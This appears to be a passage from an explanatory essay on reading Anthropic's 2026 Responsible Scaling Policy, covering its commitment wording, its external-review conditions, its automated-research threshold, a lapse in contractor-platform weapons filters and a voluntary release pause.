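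| "We will strive" | "we will strive to avoid situations where we revise the goals" (to make them easier) | An effort | Weakening a goal without having tried to meet it |
| "Would strongly consider" | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | A discussion | Never discussing a pause when there was a serious case for one |

An outsider can check the promise about risk reports by looking at when they were published, but would need internal emails or meeting minutes to prove a breach of the other promises.

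"Expect" and "strive" are hard to rank. A company that writes "expect" tells the reader more about the outcome but takes on no duty, whereas one that promises to "strive" must at least make an effort. If attackers defeat Anthropic's weapons filters next month, the company's forecast will have been wrong, but it will not have broken a promise.

The strength of "we will" also depends on what follows it. In its plans for automated research, Anthropic writes "We will" above a list of projects, including one to become better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bug bounty programs combined. The same project is a goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap, where goals are not hard commitments, and in a footnote Anthropic describes the list as an overview that adds no separate plans. Missing the goal would therefore not clearly be a breach.

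But this goal was unusually easy to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set it in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic reported completing it on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters since April. Although the company graded itself, a reader can still learn more from a goal with a date and a measure than from a firm but vague promise.

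A firm promise can also leave room for a serious failure. Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons requests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that the company disclosed in its August risk report: from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations. Anthropic later searched them and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from tests by mock attackers.

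The gap closed before the current text took effect, but it is a useful test of the wording. If the same thing happened today, a critic could say that Anthropic had failed to maintain its filters. Anthropic could answer that it had maintained them, since they had never covered contractors, and that the policy lets it depart from a safeguard described in a risk report if it reports the change. Critics have a stronger case under version 2.2, which applied for most of the period and still called for monitoring when it allowed lighter protections for trusted users.

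A company with a weakly worded framework may still do more than the framework requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy did not require this. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time." Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can end them without amending its policy.

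### When must outsiders review a risk report?

Anthropic promises a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted." A highly capable model is one past the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

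| Does the report cover a highly capable model? | Is the public version significantly redacted? | Must Anthropic obtain a full external review? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

The condition about redactions makes some sense, since any expert can review a report that is published in full. But no expert has to, and even a report without redactions may leave out data that a reviewer would want. The condition about capability is harder to defend, because Anthropic could redact the key evidence about a model that helps people make biological weapons and still not need an outside review, as long as the model was below the threshold for automated research.

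Different people judge the two conditions. Under the policy, Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. Employees who have read the full report can also object, but in July 2026 Anthropic lowered the minimum number of recipients from all staff with regular clearance to 200.

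People have already disagreed about whether the capability condition was met. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that they had not, so it had no duty to obtain a review of its August report, however much it redacted. METR reviewed two sections anyway. On November 6, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applied the policy's definition to METR's latest findings and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

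Even that announcement may not trigger the duty, because it was based on models Anthropic had not yet built. The review rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that it has no highly capable model yet. Its next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, may show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

A hurried reader could miss the condition about redactions. In its table of plans, Anthropic lists external review at the automated research threshold without mentioning redactions. The condition appears several pages later, in the section on external review.

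When the duty applies, its terms are fairly strong. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see an almost unredacted report and can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to veto, would not have met these terms.

But reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic then asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

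The policy also attaches no consequence to a bad review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. A finding like this is valuable because it shows the public that the company's argument is weak, but Anthropic can carry on as before.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, even if the two conditions don't hold. This could fill the gaps in the rule, though the review may be private. Mowshowitz points out that the Trust did not use this power for the August report and thinks it should next time.

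The Trust's independence has limits. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's investor prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The policy gives nobody a veto over a request for review, but the board could amend the policy to remove the power to request one, and would only have to consult the Trust first.

Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, which "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and reached the board and at least 200 employees without assessing whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic could therefore pass every year while its models became more dangerous. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the results.

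### Rules for reading any framework

What a reader may conclude from a framework depends on its definitions, including those in footnotes. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires "double the rate of progress," which it specifies as two years of progress in one, not researchers getting twice as much done. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would raise that year's gain to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

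If computing power still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold (81 / 3) in a year, which normally takes three years. Researchers would have to work much more than three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas and because new improvements get harder to find. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI might have to speed up their work about tenfold. The threshold is therefore much higher than a reader might assume from the word "double".

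A reader can next look for phrases such as "we determine" and "we conclude," which mark where a company decides whether its own duty applies. Anthropic, for example, must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that "we determine" is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. A reader who disagrees with Anthropic's judgment of a model cannot point to a breach unless that judgment was dishonest.

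A model that a risk report does not cover may still be dangerous. Anthropic's risk reports cover its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered them as of July 15, so its findings do not apply to a model that Anthropic released in November. The newer model may be safer or more dangerous, and a reader has to look for its system card to find out.

If a framework does not mention a risk, a reader also should not assume that the company handles it under some general promise. The same is true of procedures. Anthropic, for example, does not promise to publish its annual compliance check, so nobody should count on seeing it.

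Readers need to compare each version with the one before rather than rely on the company's summary of the changes. When Anthropic released version 3.1, it wrote on its update page that its clarifications did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it wrote in the policy's changelog that its edit to the research threshold "involves some substantive changes." In May 2026, the update page listed marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but none for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the promise to pause.

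Finally, look for a companion document that contains the legal duties, as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does.

Mowshowitz doubts that reading a framework closely helps much in predicting what a company will do. He takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way around it if a harmless model technically crosses it, and to be careful with a clearly risky model even if it stays technically below the threshold.

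Anthropic's record in 2026 partly supports him. It revised the definition of its research threshold in April and again in July, and its November pause on releases went beyond its rules. But it also announced that it had met the threshold when it could have revised the definition again. Reading a framework closely is still worthwhile, because readers can't tell whether a company has broken a promise unless they know exactly what it promised.

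### What different readers can use a framework for

A policymaker can use a framework to see which safeguards a company considers feasible and which decisions it has kept for itself. A law that copied the framework's wording could also leave the company with the power to judge itself. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. To strengthen the external review rule, a legislature could let a regulator decide whether a model is highly capable, and require a review even when the public report is complete.

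A business buying AI learns less, because a framework about catastrophes does not cover accuracy, reliability or customer data, and the business needs those promises in its contract. A framework can still help it plan. A drug company could learn from Anthropic's policy that filters may block some of its biology questions and that trusted users can get exemptions. Under the same policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so the company may not be able to negotiate away a safeguard. And since Anthropic can pause releases whenever it chooses, a business should not build a product that depends on the next model arriving on time.

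A member of the public can conclude that the company has named certain dangers and promised to report on them. Changes in the company's own assessment are the most useful thing to check. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," as Constantin reports. The policy does not define either term numerically, so a reader can tell that Anthropic became more worried but not how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. An outside review can help a reader judge whether the company's reasoning is sound. A parent cannot learn from the company's assessment or an outside review whether a chatbot is safe for a child, because Anthropic's policy does not require it to assess that risk.
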